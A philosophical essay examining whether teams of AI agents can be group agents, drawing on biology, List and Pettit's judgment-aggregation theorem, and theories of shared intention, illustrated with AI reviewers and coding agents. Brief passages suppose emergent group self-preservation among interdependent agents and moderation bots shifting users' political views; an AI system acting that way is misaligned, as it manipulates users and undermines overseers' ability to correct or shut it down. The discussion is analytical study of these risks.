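Much of the appeal of the systems view comes from biology, where simple parts make up wholes that seem to have purposes. Hammond and colleagues distinguish a termite colony's goals from its abilities, since a colony could have the goal of building a mound and be bad at it. As an example of an emergent goal in AI, they describe a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot's task is only to increase engagement or to filter out content that people dislike, but together the bots might systematically shift users' political views.

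Such a shift could be a side effect, like a traffic jam that no driver wanted. To tell, it would help to know what the bots would do if some event moved opinion back. It would be useful to say that the group had a political goal if the bots changed their methods and pushed opinion towards the same place as before, but not if opinion just ended up wherever engagement was highest.

Natural selection is a reason to expect this kind of persistence from a colony. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* quotes the entomologist William Morton Wheeler, who called insect colonies "superorganisms" and saw no purpose in an ant colony beyond maintaining itself until it could produce other colonies. Colonies that did this badly left fewer descendants, which helps explain why behaviour in the surviving colonies suits the colony as a whole.

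*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that if specialised AI systems are more efficient, they will have to coordinate, and that group agency may easily emerge from this. Although AI teams don't reproduce, market pressure could take the place of natural selection if it acted on whole teams, because companies keep the teams that work and scrap the ones that don't. If a company trains or discards a team according to its collective results, the team's behaviour should gradually come to promote its success. Replacing one model at a time according to individual scores instead favours models that are good individually but may not work well together.

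Colonies and bodies also depend on shared interests. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* reviews how cells came to form bodies and insects colonies, and concludes that a higher-level individual evolves to the extent that its members' evolutionary interests coincide. The first multicellular organisms were small groups of clones, so cells that helped the group reproduce were also passing on their own genes.

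What copies of a language model pursue depends largely on their instructions, even though the copies look like clones. If one copy has a buyer's instructions and another has a seller's, they will haggle. Two unrelated models with the same instructions may have more in common than those two copies do. An engineer can therefore create a shared interest much faster than evolution can, and remove it just as fast, by editing a few lines of text.

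A colony also has a lasting boundary. *Revising the Superorganism* counts colonies as individuals partly because, once formed, they do not dissolve or merge with one another. By contrast, many AI teams exist for a single task, and an engineer can quickly merge two of them.

Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, use a looser kind of boundary called a Markov blanket, a set of states between the inside of a system and the outside. Anyone who knows those states learns nothing more about the outside by examining the inside. They simulated 100 birds that each inferred which way to head from the headings of their neighbours. As the birds lined up, a Markov blanket formed around a flock. Some birds served as the flock's senses, others acted on its surroundings, and the rest formed its interior. Maisto and colleagues conclude that the flock was an agent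 made of smaller agents.

Markov blankets may be too common to be good evidence of agency, though. A traffic jam might have one too, since the rest of the traffic presumably affects the cars in the middle only through the cars at either end. The flock's response to attack is also weak evidence of a goal. When a simulated predator appeared, the birds that sensed it fled in random directions and alarmed their neighbours, and the birds lost their alignment sooner when a large flock had already formed. This suggests that information travels quickly through a flock, but a flock that loses its alignment sooner is not obviously pursuing anything as a group.

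Maisto and colleagues also mention a proposal that cancer can begin when cells stop communicating and pursue their own goals instead of the body's. The equivalent in an AI team would be an agent that ignores its teammates and keeps improving its own score. But the comparison assumes that the team has a goal for the agent to abandon, and that goal may be only the engineer's. The biological side is also disputed. Some writers hold that organisms have a kind of agency that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain. *Biological agency* argues that this idea is theoretically unsound and that current biology does not support it.

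None of this rules out group agency in AI. Hammond and colleagues think it could develop more easily in AI agents than in animals, because AI agents can more readily share information, copy themselves and update their behaviour. They also suggest that agents that come to rely on each other might develop self-preservation as a subgoal of the group, even if no single agent has it. The group would then share an interest that nobody had written into its instructions.

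### Agents assembled from parts that are not agents

Even without the analogies, it is fairly easy to describe an agent whose parts are not agents. A text file that contains the words "keep the shop in stock" does nothing. A program that forecasts sales has no goal of selling anything, and a script that places orders will order any quantity it is given. Suppose the three are connected so that the script orders what the forecast and the file together imply, and each week's sales correct the forecast. The combined system represents its surroundings, has a goal and acts on it, as List's definition requires.

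The actor and critic are a more formal case. For a simple one-step version, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a coarser description of the two modules as one agent choosing actions to maximise reward is accurate, and that it stays accurate under the interventions their model allows. This explains why the pair seems to have an incentive to influence the state of the environment, even though a standard method for finding incentives implies that neither module has one. The incentive appears in the coarser description because the single agent earns its reward by influencing the environment.

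Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a limit on building agents this way. Suppose that each part of a would-be agent follows a fixed policy that would stay the same whatever changed elsewhere in the system, and that the coarser description keeps different inputs to the would-be agent distinct. Then the whole is an agent only in the trivial sense in which anything is. Arranging unresponsive parts does not make them responsive, which is why it matters in the shop example that sales correct the forecast.

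How far this restricts teams of language models depends on what counts as a change of policy. A model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, but a new message can still change how it responds, and Miehling and colleagues count this as adaptation.

### Components that are no longer simple

Miehling and colleagues set out to explain how agency could emerge from agents much simpler than the system as a whole. In early 2025 they could describe language models as working with correlations and rank them below self-driving cars in knowledge of outcomes, but that ranking is now out of date. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested twelve AI agents on invented stories and data, each generated from a hidden causal model. The tasks covered every level of Pearl's hierarchy, and all the agents worked out the causal structure behind the stories almost perfectly. On tasks marked right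 or wrong, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% in an exam modelled on real data and 90.4% in a harder exam.

A defender of the systems view could reply that these agents could run code, so each was already a model with tools, the kind of combination Miehling and colleagues had in mind. This reply is fair for the tasks that required data analysis, but less convincing for working out causal structure from a story, which mostly requires reading. Models have also had more trouble with long, open-ended questions about what would have happened otherwise. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) found six models far from perfect on these, though the best of them, GPT-5.5, is older than GPT-6 Astra.

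The claim about metacognition has held up better. Leban and colleagues asked the agents for ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time, but the ranges contained it less often. In three quarters of the misses, the range was centred on the truth but too narrow, which means the agents were overconfident. If interaction can still improve strong models, it may do so by correcting this overconfidence, provided that the agents do not simply make one another more confident.

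Stronger components also change what a defender of system-level agency has to show. If one model with a few tools meets the three conditions to a high degree, a team of such models is already a group of agents. The defender then has to show that the team meets the conditions in some way its members do not, for example by adapting to a change that no member could have handled or even recognised alone.

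We also cannot assume that capable agents combine as insects do. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* describes an experiment in which groups of ants and groups of people had to manoeuvre a load through the same puzzle. Ants did better in larger groups, although no single ant could grasp the puzzle as a whole. People understood the puzzle and on average outperformed the ants, but they became less efficient as their groups grew. When the researchers restricted communication, groups of people settled on the most obvious moves, which helped them agree but made the puzzle harder to solve. A team of strong models may be more like the people than the ants, in which case its performance would depend heavily on how its members reach decisions together.

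## The group-agency view, in which a collective has its own judgments and goals

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set out the best-known philosophical theory of group agency, which starts from the way members reach decisions together. They argue that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above the people who compose them. They rely on a functionalist account, which Pauer-Studer (2014) summarises as the view that an agent consists in a method of turning representations and motivations into actions. A committee could therefore be an agent if it had such a method.

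If a committee votes on every question and treats the results as its beliefs, those beliefs can contradict one another even when each member's beliefs are consistent.

### Majorities that contradict one another

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, repeat an example in which three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract (call this *p*) and the defendant's behaviour broke it (*q*). The judges might answer as follows:

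| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but if the court voted on all three questions, it would hold that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable for breaking it. This happens because the two majorities consist of different people. Members 1 and 2 accept *p*, members 1 and 3 accept *q*, and only member 1 accepts both.

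List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. It can affect any group that needs reasons for its decisions, such as a promotions committee that has to judge a candidate's qualifications and experience as well as decide on the promotion.

### The impossibility theorem

It is natural to look for a better voting rule. List and Pettit proved that no rule can meet all six of the following conditions:

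| Condition | What it requires | How a group could give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of consistent views the members might hold | Rely on the members to have similar enough views |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which member holds which view | Let one person decide |
| Systematicity | The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, in the same way for every proposition | Settle some questions first and derive the others from them |
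| Completeness | The group accepts each proposition on its agenda or accepts its negation | Leave some questions open |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a proposition and its negation | Accept contradictions |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts every proposition on its agenda that follows from what it already accepts | Refuse to draw conclusions |

The theorem assumes at least two members and an agenda that includes *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the negation of "*p* and *q*". In the proof, anonymity and systematicity together imply that two propositions with equally many supporters must get the same verdict. In the court, two members accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept the negation of "*p* and *q*", so the court must accept all three propositions or none of them.

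The collective breaks one of the conditions whether it accepts all three propositions (*p*, *q*, and the negation of "*p* and *q*") or none of them. If it accepts all three, deductive closure commits it to "*p* and *q*", which it has also denied. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "*p* and *q*" because it has not accepted the negation, and deductive closure then requires it to accept *p*, which it has not done.

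The same argument works for any larger odd number of members. One can add members in pairs, where one accepts both *p* and *q* and the other accepts neither. Each pair raises all three totals by one. With an even number, the members can split equally over "*p* and *q*", and the group must then accept either both that proposition and its negation or neither of them.

The proof requires neither majority rule nor human members, so it also applies to a rule that requires two-thirds support and to a panel of language models. It concerns judgments about what is true. In a companion paper, List and Pettit (2004) compared it with similar results about combining preferences, which matter more for bargaining.

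### Letting the premises decide

A group that wants consistent judgments has to relax at least one condition. Accepting contradictions or refusing to draw conclusions would make its judgments too irrational to guide action, so List and Pettit concentrate on the other four conditions.

Leaving questions open can keep a group consistent, but it often prevents the group from reaching a decision. With *k* questions to settle, a group stays consistent if it accepts only what more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. The court has three questions, so the threshold is more than two-thirds, which requires all three judges to agree. They are not unanimous on any of the questions, so the court would leave all three open.

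Relying on similar views works if the members can line up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. When the number of members is odd, majority voting then gives the group the judgments of the person in the middle. Letting one person decide also gives the group that person's judgments. Both solutions are practical, but they give little reason to think that the group has a point of view of its own, because one member already holds all of the group's judgments.

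In a premise-based procedure, the group votes on *p* and on *q* and derives the rest, so the court finds the defendant liable although two of the three judges disagree. This gives up systematicity, because the group settles "*p* and *q*" by logic instead of by counting who accepts it.

Even here, member 1 agrees with the court about everything. List and Pettit have another example in which nobody agrees with the group. The workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these three claims, so all of them oppose the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each claim, so the premise-based procedure leads the company to make the sacrifice anyway.

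Logic does not determine which propositions should count as premises. The court could instead keep its verdict that the defendant is not liable and stop accepting *p* or *q*. List and Pettit point out that people often disagree about which propositions should be the premises, so the premise-based procedure works only where the group can agree on them.

### Three AI reviewers and one release

The workers' example carries over easily to a team of AI agents. Suppose that three AI reviewers must decide whether to release a program, and that an engineer has told them to release it only if it is secure, fast enough and easy to withdraw if something goes wrong. They report the following:

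| | Secure? | Fast enough? | Easy to withdraw? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the team votes on the three premises and derives the conclusion, it releases the program against the advice of all three reviewers. Testing the reviewers separately can therefore be misleading. An engineer who asked each of them "Would you release this?" would hear "no" three times and might reasonably expect the team not to release the program.

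The premise-based procedure can be reasonable, though. If each reviewer is right about each question 80% of the time, and their errors are all independent, a majority of the three is right about each question 89.6% of the time. The premise-based procedure then releases a program that meets all three requirements 72% of the time, compared with 52% for a direct vote on the release. But it is also more likely to release a program that fails exactly one requirement, doing so 8.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for the direct vote.

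The direct vote is therefore better if a bad release would be very harmful, and the premise-based procedure is better if delays would cause serious problems. An engineer can make the team more or less cautious by changing how it combines the reviewers' answers, without changing the reviewers themselves.

### Why the answers to one question are not enough

Now imagine a second team in which all three reviewers think the program is fast enough and easy to withdraw but insecure. They also all vote against release, and this time the premise-based procedure gives the same result. Every reviewer in both teams voted against release, yet the first team releases the program and the second does not.

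For this reason, List and Pettit conclude in *Group agency and supervenience* (2006) that a rational group's judgment on a proposition is a function of its members' whole sets of judgments across many propositions, and not in general of their judgments on that proposition alone. Someone who wants to know whether the team will release the program has to ask the reviewers about security, speed and withdrawal as well as about release.

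This is compatible with the members and their organisation fixing everything about the group, so the theory does not need a group mind independent of the members. If two teams use the same procedure and their reviewers give the same answers to every question, the teams must reach the same conclusion. Philosophers say that the group's judgments *supervene* on those of the members, meaning that, given the same organisation, the group's judgments cannot differ unless the members' judgments differ too.

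But anyone who has the reviewers' full answers can work out the team's conclusion in a few seconds, so by Bedau's standard the result is hardly even weakly emergent. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit's core argument is invalid, because a group can believe what few of its members believe even if its beliefs are not hard to reduce to facts about the members or to predict from those facts. This objection seems right for a single vote. Prediction becomes harder when a team makes decisions over months and each depends on earlier ones, but that difficulty comes from the team's history and not from the dilemma.

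*Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* suggests that group agency may not require even dependence on the members' whole sets of judgments. Systematic feedback between the group's rationality and how its members are disposed to behave would probably be enough. In an AI team, for example, reviewers might read the team's past decisions and change how they vote. This would bring the theory close to the systems view, since the team's judgments and its members would shape each other.

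### Whether a group is more than its voting rule

A critic can object that a voting rule is only a procedure that individuals apply. The reviewers make the judgments, a short script combines them, and "the team's judgment" is just a name for the script's output. When friends vote on where to have lunch, nobody thinks the vote creates a new agent.

Defenders of the group-agency view should concede that voting once on lunch does not make a group an agent, since their claim covers only groups that treat their conclusions as commitments, reason from them later and act on them. But a group can be an agent even if a procedure produces its judgments. The actor and critic in a reinforcement-learning system follow procedures too, and on a functionalist account any agent is a procedure of this kind being carried out. Opponents need some further reason why a procedure carried out by agents cannot constitute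 an agent when a procedure carried out by simpler parts can.

This reply allows for group agency, but we still need a reason to believe in any particular case of it. In the 2021 paper on AI, List argues that if we cannot explain how a collective behaves without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think that it is one. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same reason. Economists, for instance, explain what firms do by treating them as agents that maximise profit, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a strategic game.

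The argument is only as strong as the claim that we need a group agent to explain what the group does, and sceptics deny that group minds explain anything further. It does not support treating the three reviewers as a group agent, since their answers and the rule already explain the release. The argument would be stronger for a team that worked for a year, replaced several of its models and kept finding new ways to meet the same commitments.

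According to List, disagreement among the members is not evidence against group agency, provided that we still need the group agent to explain what the group does overall. List treats being reliably predictable as an agent as good evidence that a thing meets the three conditions, though a predictable thing might still fail them. Dennett, by contrast, thinks that such predictability is enough to make a thing an agent.

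### Companies as a precedent for AI

List sees group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence with social hardware. A person's agency runs on a brain, a robot's on electronics and a company's on people who follow its procedures. A team of AI agents would combine electronic and social hardware, since its members are electronic but organised like a company.

People make up a company, but they usually only cause an AI system to exist and behave as it does. List accepts that the impossibility results have no counterpart for an AI system and its designers, since there is no reason to think the designers' attitudes determine the system's. An AI team is made up of its member agents, so the impossibility theorem applies to the team and those agents. The engineers cause the team to exist and behave as it does, but they are not part of it.

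List thinks group agents matter in practice largely because they can be held responsible. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company, but nobody had a degree of legal responsibility that seemed to match the harm. List thinks that treating the company itself as responsible could have filled this gap.

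To be responsible, an agent must also be able to make judgments about right and wrong and respond to them, have access to the relevant information, and control its choices. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the AI, or at least its legal representatives, can bear responsibility for what it does. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, given the technical challenges and the other ways of checking an AI system's quality.

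### Crowds, swarms and pooled answers

In an interview published by Franklin and Rachman (2026), List discussed how the theory bears on "swarms" of AI agents. List gave the example of a crowd flowing through a public space, which might have emergent properties but is not a group agent. Each pedestrian has somewhere to go, but the crowd, like the traffic jam, lacks the organisation needed to have a goal of its own.

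Some populations of AI agents look like crowds in this respect. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes experiments in which randomly paired language-model agents each picked a word and earned a reward if the words matched. The agents saw only their own recent interactions, and nobody told them they belonged to a group. In some cases the whole population settled on a word its members disfavoured.

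The result resembles the workers' decision to give up their pay rise, since in both cases the collective reaches an outcome its members did not want. But the company bases its decision on premises it accepts, and it could revise the decision if one of them turned out to be false. The population of word-pickers has a habit but, as far as the experiment shows, no reasons for it. A gap between what the members want and what the group does is therefore poor evidence of agency on its own.

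Matija Franklin, a researcher on agent safety at Google DeepMind, asked List whether the year's complex and sometimes worrying behaviour by AI systems showed early signs of group agency. List found the behaviour scary for society and intellectually fascinating, then changed the subject to pooling judgments to improve performance. List recalled that in the 1990s the political scientist Nicholas Miller studied multiple-choice exams and invented an "aggregate student" who always gave the most popular answer in the class. This student did much better than the average real student.

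The usual explanation is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is independently right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 92% of the time in a group of eleven.

The theorem also covers panels of AI advisers. Fujie (2026) points out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that adding advisers makes it more likely that at least one of them visibly disagrees. Among eleven independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the chance of some disagreement is 98%, which is higher than the chance that the majority is right. Fujie shows that this happens whenever the advisers' accuracy is below 80%, once the panel is large enough, so a split panel may be working as it should.

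None of this makes the pool an agent, since the aggregate student doesn't want the high marks it gets and has no beliefs about history that could affect its answers in geography. IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, is a less clear case. Boer and Sileno's *Anchoring Distributed Agency* describes it as a coalition of question-answering agents that competed to produce the highest-scoring answer. An exam marker could pick the best answer from a pile of papers without making the pile an agent, so if Watson as a whole was an agent, the reason must lie in how it used its answers to play the game.

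### What an AI team would need

To meet List and Pettit's standard, an AI team would first need attitudes that last. Their example is a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it has to decide in September whether to cut spending on everything else, it must either accept the cuts or revise one of its earlier promises.

A team of language models can have a history of this kind only if something preserves it, most obviously a shared record of decisions. The record must also guide what the team does. If an engineer replaced all three reviewers and the new ones still applied last month's ruling on what counts as "secure", we could reasonably attribute the ruling to the team. If the new reviewers ignored the record, it would only document past decisions.

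The team would also need to notice and repair contradictions. Many AI teams have a coordinating model that could do this, but if the coordinator's view always prevails, the team has given up anonymity and its judgments are the coordinator's. Boer and Sileno note that developers often call components agents even when they have little autonomy and a central program directs the work. The case for a group agent would be stronger if any reviewer could point out a conflict and the team then voted again on the premises.

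Finally, the team's conclusions would have to lead to action. Three reviewers meet this condition if their conclusion triggers the release, but not if they only send a report to a manager, because the manager is then the one who acts. The team would need a goal as well as beliefs, but an engineer could supply the goal by telling the team to pursue safe releases.

The two coding agents fall short of this if each keeps its own note of their agreement and checks it only when that serves its own goal. List would probably place them with the villagers who cooperate and may share an intention without forming a group agent. They would come closer if they kept one record that bound them both, agreed how to extend it to functions they had not discussed, and used a script to accept only the edits that followed from it.

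## Whether agreeing on a goal makes several agents one

Two agents can have the same goal without pursuing it together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates this with a case from the philosopher John Searle. When it starts to rain, people in different parts of a park each run to a shelter in the middle. On another day, the same people make the same movements as part of a dance. They are acting together only in the dance. Searle thought the difference lay in what they intended.

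The dancers have a shared intention, which is a set of linked intentions or commitments by which several agents do something together. Philosophers disagree about what the links are, and therefore about how close the dancers come to being a single agent.

One example can serve for all the main accounts. Suppose two coding agents are building an online shop. The stock agent writes the program that keeps track of the warehouse, and the checkout agent writes the page where customers pay. They negotiate an interface, a fixed format for one program to request information from another. The checkout page will send a product number, and the stock program will reply with the exact number of items left at that moment. Then the stock agent discovers that the warehouse also supplies a high-street shop and records that shop's sales only at night, so nobody can supply an exact live number. The checkout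 agent does not know this and is still writing code that relies on that number.

### What parallel goals permit

Suppose first that the two agents had never agreed on anything. Each agent's own user had told it to get live stock numbers working, and each knew the other had the same goal. The stock agent could then drop the goal and start on something else without telling the checkout agent.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) illustrates the point with two drivers. A is leading B home because B does not know the way. Each intends to do their part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises A has forgotten where B lives, A has to give up the intention, and nothing in the arrangement stops A from speeding away. If B recognises a street and no longer needs a guide, B can pull over to enjoy the scenery.

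The arrangement can fail even if neither driver discovers anything. If B stops because of engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B may foresee this and be afraid to stop. Similarly, if the stock agent stopped sending messages for an hour to fix a bug, the checkout agent might assume it had given up and redesign the page without stock numbers.

### Bratman's interlocking plans

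The philosopher Michael Bratman starts from the way one person plans. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston next month has to get a ticket, cannot also fly to Paris that day, and can decide later how to get from the airport to the house. A rational planner fills in such plans in time, keeps them consistent and does not reopen them without new information. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, argues that people need little more than this to act together. Two people share an intention to travel to Boston if:

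1. Each intends that they travel there together.
2. Each intends that they do so partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other into the boot of a car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans mesh and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal.
5. All of this is out in the open between them.

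Two plans mesh if both can succeed. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple, their plans do not mesh. Plans can mesh even when the reasons behind them differ. The stock agent might have the interface as a goal because its user hates selling items that have run out, and the checkout agent might have the same goal because its user wants fewer complaints.

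Bratman offers the five conditions as sufficient for a shared intention and leaves open whether they are necessary. The conditions do not require a new subject, because every intention on the list belongs to one of the two people.

The philosopher David Velleman raised a difficulty for the first condition. People can intend only what they take to be up to them, and what two people do together is not up to either one alone. Velleman's solution was for each to intend the joint action if the other intends it too. But two agents that each say "I will if you will" may have settled nothing, since both could do nothing without breaking their word. Bratman replies that I can intend that we act if I can be confident that my intention will help lead you to form a matching one. Similarly, someone can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if they can reasonably predict sunshine.

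When the stock agent learns that the interface is impossible, it can no longer intend that the two of them build it, so the first condition fails and the shared intention ends. If they also share an intention to open a working shop, the stock agent has a reason to report the problem, because the checkout agent's plans no longer fit with anything the stock program can do. If the interface was all they shared, Bratman's conditions give the stock agent no further reason to report it.

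A duty to tell would then have to come from elsewhere, such as a promise or a moral rule against letting others rely on something false. Bratman thinks such duties are common in human life but separable from shared intention. The members of a string quartet could still play beautifully together even if they all admired Ayn Rand, the novelist who defended selfishness, and insisted that they owed one another nothing.

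### Gilbert's joint commitment

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks that acting together consists partly in what people owe one another. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022) gives the example of Marta and José walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta is in a position to demand that he keep walking, but a passer-by is not. José also needs Marta's agreement to leave without fault, so it isn't enough for him to announce that he is going home.

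On Gilbert's account, two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", which means acting, as far as they can, as a single endorser of the goal would. A joint commitment forms when each person openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other, and both know that they have done so. Neither can cancel it alone unless they have some special understanding.

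A collective goal in this sense can exist even if nobody personally wants it. Marta may secretly plan to start a quarrel halfway to the bank, and José to complain about his knee. *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009) gives an example closer to the coding agents, in which Ned and Olive are hiking up a hill. Ned soon realises the top is too far and decides to go only halfway, but says nothing yet. On the path they meet Pam, who asks Olive how far they intend to go. Olive says they intend to go to the top, and Gilbert thinks Olive's answer is true.

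On this view, the shared intention to build the interface survives the stock agent's discovery. The stock agent cannot cancel it alone, so it has to raise the matter with the checkout agent. Gilbert allows that incapacity is a special case, in which people usually just say they have to stop. But if the stock agent silently moved on to other work, the checkout agent would have grounds for complaint.

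Many philosophers find the ban on leaving without the others' consent too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a weaker rule from Abraham Roth, under which any participant may revise the plan when circumstances change, and the others must go along unless they think there has been a mistake. This rule suits the interface better, since the checkout agent's consent cannot make the warehouse record its sales any faster. The exception for mistakes also matters, because the checkout agent might know of another database that records the high-street sales every minute, in which case the stock agent was wrong to think the interface impossible.

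A deeper problem is that if both parties secretly intend to break a joint commitment, it does not explain any coordination between them. Gilbert answers that a collective goal can motivate people by itself. For example, "we are storming the Bastille" explains why someone is running forward. That may be true of people who take their commitments seriously, but anyone predicting whether Marta and José will reach the bank should still consider the quarrel and the knee.

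Bratman's theory seems to assume less than Gilbert's, although *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity* (Smith, 2015) questions this. Gilbert calls people with a joint commitment a "plural subject". Although the term suggests a new agent, Gilbert writes that several people cannot constitute a single body of the relevant kind and can only emulate one. Even on Gilbert's account, then, Ned and Olive remain two people who have to act as if they were one.

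### A goal that includes a duty to tell

Levesque and colleagues were computer scientists, and they wanted a definition precise enough to predict when the members of a team will communicate. They began with one agent. An agent has a persistent goal *p*, which it holds for a reason *q*, if:

1. It believes that *p* is not yet true.
2. It wants *p* to become true.
3. It goes on wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* can never be true, or that *q* no longer holds.

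We cannot extend this definition to a pair by treating the pair as a single agent and replacing belief with mutual belief, because the result fails if either agent can learn something privately. Two agents mutually believe something if both believe it, both believe that both believe it, and so on. When the stock agent finds that the interface is impossible, it has to drop the goal, so the two agents no longer share it. Yet the extended definition requires both to keep the goal until they *mutually* believe that the interface is impossible, and the checkout agent still thinks it can be built. The definition therefore implies that they never had a joint goal.

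Levesque and colleagues repaired the definition with a weaker kind of goal. Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, give a slightly fuller version, in which an agent has a weak goal *p* if it is in one of four states:

- It does not believe that *p* is true yet, and it wants *p* to become true.
- It believes that *p* is true, and it wants the two of them to believe this mutually.
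- It believes that *p* can never be true, and it wants the two of them to believe this mutually.
- It believes that the reason *q* no longer holds, and it wants the two of them to believe this mutually.

Two agents have a joint persistent goal *p* if they mutually believe that *p* is not yet true and that each wants it to be. They must also keep mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that *p* is impossible, or that the condition *q* no longer holds.

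With this definition, the joint goal ends as soon as the stock agent makes its discovery, because one of the two has stopped wanting the interface. But the stock agent is still committed to making the bad news known to both of them. Levesque and colleagues prove that this commitment lasts until the two agree about whether the goal is achieved or impossible. Meanwhile, the checkout agent keeps working even if it suspects that something is wrong, which is reasonable because it can count on the stock agent to tell it. Most joint projects would fail if each agent gave up at the first doubt.

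The proof assumes that agents can always deliver their messages and that an agent never changes its mind about what is impossible. Both assumptions can fail in software. The stock agent's program might crash before it sends the message, or the agent might find a better database an hour after deciding the goal is impossible. The two agents could use the reason *q* for some protection by agreeing in advance that their commitment will lapse on a certain date.

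A single agent that sees that its goal is hopeless can drop it, but in a team, the member who sees this has to tell the others. Suppose that the two coding agents recorded every finding in a shared file and always read the file before doing anything else. One agent would then hardly ever know something about the goal that the other didn't, and the simple definition that failed earlier, which treats the pair as one agent, would work fairly well. AI agents could come much closer to this than two drivers could. They would be like one agent in what they know about their goal, but they might not choose their next goal as one agent would.

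### Joint action and a joint agent

Cohen and Levesque (1991) remark in *Teamwork* that a convoy seems to act more like a single agent with its own beliefs and goals than ordinary traffic does. But the theory that Levesque and colleagues built explains those goals by the drivers' mental states. Once driver B is home, the convoy has nothing left to do and no way of deciding where to go next.

Agreement on one goal is enough for joint action. An agent like a person or a company can also form new goals, rank its goals and revise them. None of the three accounts requires the pair to do this. Levesque and colleagues leave ranking out of their definition for a single agent too, and note that a better version would let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one.

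If the two agents had agreed only on the interface, each goes back to its own instructions once the stock agent reports its discovery, and they have to bargain again. If they had also agreed that never selling an item they do not have matters more than opening on Friday, they could hold back five of every item to cover the high-street shop's sales, even if the extra work delayed the opening. The new goal would follow from the pair's own ranking, and neither agent would need to ask what its own user preferred. This is closer to what List and Pettit expect of a group agent, whose earlier judgments constrain its later ones.

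The boundary between several agents and one is not sharp. Bratman points out that a shared intention gives people a framework for bargaining and deliberating about the details, so agents that act together already form and revise many smaller goals. Two agents that share an intention to open the shop might well think of holding back five items as a means to that end. The case is harder when their larger aims conflict. They are still two agents if each then falls back on what it wanted separately, but it becomes more useful to describe them as one if they settle the conflict by a ranking that both treat as binding and can revise when it works badly.

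A joint agent can also exist without joint action by all its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a graduate student whose research money comes from the United States' effort to win the space race. The student wants a career and a way to pay the mortgage, and does not care about the space race. If the United States is an agent, the student is part of it without sharing its goal. A model that only translates product descriptions could be part of an AI team in the same way. The simulated birds to which Maisto and colleagues attribute joint agency are a more extreme case, because nothing in them represents "our plans".

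Some philosophers would resist explaining group action by the members' intentions. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, stresses that orchestras, parliaments and corporations make possible actions and attitudes that could not exist outside them. For example, a parliament can pass a law, which its members cannot do when they meet informally. Similarly, only an AI team as a whole might have permission to release a program. But that permission would not give the team a goal, so we would still have to ask how it decides what to release.

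### Whether language models can hold commitments

Bratman and Gilbert wrote about people, and language models may not be able to share intentions at all. Zhang and Varshney argue in *Conceptualizing Agency* that AI systems cannot, because they cannot take part in mutual reason-giving. In their view, people who act together can explain what each is doing by what the group is doing, and can rely on one another for the parts of the explanation they lack. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the whole plan but can defer to the captain, who does.

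Zhang and Varshney think that people who share a goal become one agent only if each recognises the other as a conscious being who understands the task. In their view, a playwright who replaces an actor with an AI voice is working alone with an elaborate tool, however convincing the voice is. Their argument is about people working with AI, but it applies at least as strongly to two AI agents, since they would not consider either agent conscious.

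The functional reply is that anything that plays the role of a commitment is a commitment. Bratman identifies shared intention by its roles in coordinating action, planning and bargaining, and allows that other psychological mechanisms might fill those roles. For Smith and Cohen, a commitment is a goal that an agent keeps for long enough. They present their formulas as a specification for software to satisfy, and do not expect the software to reason with the formulas. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) likewise describes its principles as specifications for artificial agents.

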